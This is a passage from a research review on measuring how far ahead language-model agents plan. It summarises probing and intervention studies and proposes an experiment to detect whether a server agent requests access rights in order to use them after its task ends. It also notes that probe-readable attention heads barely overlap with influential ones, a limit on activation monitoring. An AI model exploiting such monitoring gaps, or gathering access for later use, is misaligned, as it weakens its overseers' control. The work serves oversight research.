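Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, measured look-ahead without rewards. They trained small language models on artificial tasks. They compressed each model's activity while it read the prompt, and its state just before it wrote each later token, into short codes, then measured how much information the two codes shared.

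When the models wrote sentences in an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its starting level by the tenth token. When they had to find a route through a network of points, it stayed high for later points on the route. On short routes, the activity during the prompt held more information about the second point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal, but note that the point next to the goal is probably less uncertain.

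Each route-finding prompt had two correct routes and a decoy. On short routes, a model's activity held 7.6 times as much information about the correct route it didn't take as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was 1.45. So these models kept some track of the alternative route, and how far ahead they computed depended on the task. Because the measure is an average over many prompts, it can't show the planning horizon of a single decision.

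Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids that it could see in full. They trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity either before or after it had reasoned in writing. Before the reasoning, the decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time and the next five moves 7.3% of the time. After the reasoning, its accuracy rose to 66.5% for the next move but fell for sequences of five or more.

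Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but a decoder that used only the rough direction of the goal would also do much better than that, because routes across a grid often repeat the same move.

The same researchers tested whether the agent would fetch a key that it needed to open a door, and it did in every run. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the detour might mistake it for a step towards a later reward.

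Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, used traps, which are options that look best at the next step but lead somewhere bad. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by following links through a database. It often chose a trap at the first step when it relied on step-by-step scores, and much less often when it simulated what would follow. This result follows partly from the researchers' definition of reasoning as choosing the option with the best immediate score, which amounts to a decision horizon of one step. Traps are still a useful test for any agent, because near and distant rewards favour different choices.

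### Horizons that a model reads or states

A model can represent a long time span without planning over it. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) gave seven models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, sentences that differed only in a time phrase. A family might be waiting for a child to be born "tomorrow", "in a decade" or "in five hundred years". The researchers trained probes to separate short horizons from long ones, then measured where ten durations fell along each probe's direction.

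Position along that direction grew roughly with the logarithm of the duration, so the step from a week to a month was about as large as the step from ten years to fifty. Averaged over layers, the logarithmic curve explained 90.5% to 95.4% of the variation in position, depending on the model. This doesn't rule out that the models only put the durations in order, because the ten durations are so evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale that their rank alone explains 99% of the variation in their logarithms. Gupta and Shenk compared several curves, including one based on rank, and favour the logarithmic one.

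They also ranked the models' attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, once by how well a probe could read the horizon from each head and once by how much altering the head changed the output. The two top-ten lists shared almost no heads, and in most cases they shared none. Someone monitoring the most readable heads would therefore be watching parts of the network that had little influence on the output.

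This work measures the horizon that a prompt describes, not how far ahead the model plans. The two can differ, just as a person can read about a cathedral that took two centuries to build while planning only a few hours ahead.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it would prefer $100 today or $120 in a year. Gupta and Shenk cite work by Mazyaki and colleagues (2025) that adapts psychological tests to see whether models favour present or future options. The answers are weak evidence of an agent's planning horizon. The model receives neither sum, and its training text contains many human answers to such questions, so it can give a patient answer by imitation. It might also be answering as an adviser or as a typical person.

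Even a sincere answer would concern the wrong timescale. Choosing the $120 implies a discount factor above 0.83 per year, but it doesn't show how the agent weighs rewards that are three or thirty turns apart. Training with γ = 1 and one reward per task gave the agent no reason to prefer earlier rewards within a task, and never rewarded anything that happened after the task ended. A better test would offer the agent a choice between a quick fix for partial credit and a slower one for full credit, and vary the delay. If its stated preferences predicted those choices under different wordings, they would be more informative.

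### A procedure for open-weight agents

No published work seems to split a language-model agent's value estimates by delay. In the closest study, *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) read action values from three open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, without splitting them by delay. The models moved through 5 × 5 grids with hidden obstacles or shopped on WebShop, a simulated website. For the grids, the value of a move was the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far. For WebShop, the researchers tried each product link and averaged the final reward over 40 continuations.

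Probes trained on some tasks then ranked the actions in others:

| | Probe right, agent wrong | Agent right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34–58% of decisions | 0.1–1.8% |
| WebShop | 40–44% | 8–13% |

Some advantage for the probes is expected, because they learned from the right answers and the agents did not. The interventions are more informative. Pushing the agents' activity along the probe's direction had small and inconsistent effects on their choices. Luo and colleagues then learned a second direction from how activity naturally changes when the values of actions differ. Pushing along this direction shifted choices more consistently, especially in late layers. It raised success on 100 new grids from 14% to 30% for the weakest model and from 59% to 68% for the largest.

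The same design could test a planning horizon if event forecasts replaced the single value. If the server agent runs on an open-weight model, experimenters could let it work through several hundred tasks, continue each run for a while after the repair, and record the turn at which each event happened. They would then freeze the agent and train a small forecaster to predict, from the agent's activity before each turn, the chance of each event at each of the next twenty turns. They would also force actions that the agent rejects and sample what follows, using many more than 40 continuations if an event is rare.

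A forecaster with thousands of inputs can memorise these tasks, so a good fit to them would show very little. The next stage is to test the forecaster on new tasks. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), which probes whether an agent has a key and whether a door is open, puts every occurrence of a given situation on the same side of the split between training and test data. For the server agent, it would be safer to put all the turns of a task on the same side, since neighbouring turns share most of their text.

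The forecasts should beat both the average frequency of each event at each delay and an equally simple forecaster given only the transcript. If the agent has already written that it will ask for access and then check the backups, the transcript contains its plan. Testing both before and after the written reasoning would help to distinguish plans the agent has already written down from those it has not. Success at a delay of twelve turns would show that the agent's activity contains information about events that far ahead, but not that the information affects its choices. Failure might only mean that the forecaster was too simple. In the grids that Arghal and colleagues used, a linear probe identified the contents of 39.1% of squares, while a nonlinear one reached 75.7% on grids of the same size.

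The last stage is to change the forecast inside the network and see whether the agent's choice changes. Experimenters could lower the forecast that the agent will use its rights after the repair, count how often it still asks for them, and compare the result with that of random changes of the same size. If the agent's choice stayed the same, the forecast might still matter, since Luo and colleagues found that the probe's direction is often the wrong one to push. Arghal and colleagues could change their agent's moves only by replacing its activity in every layer at once.

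If requests did become rarer, the edit might just have made the agent less inclined to ask for anything. The experimenters could help check this by repeating the edit in a version of the task where the rights expire as soon as the repair is done. The edit should make little difference there, because the agent could not use the rights later anyway. If requests fell clearly more in the original task, that would be good evidence that later use influenced this request, at the delays tested. The comparison would not reveal a use that the experimenters had left off their list of events.
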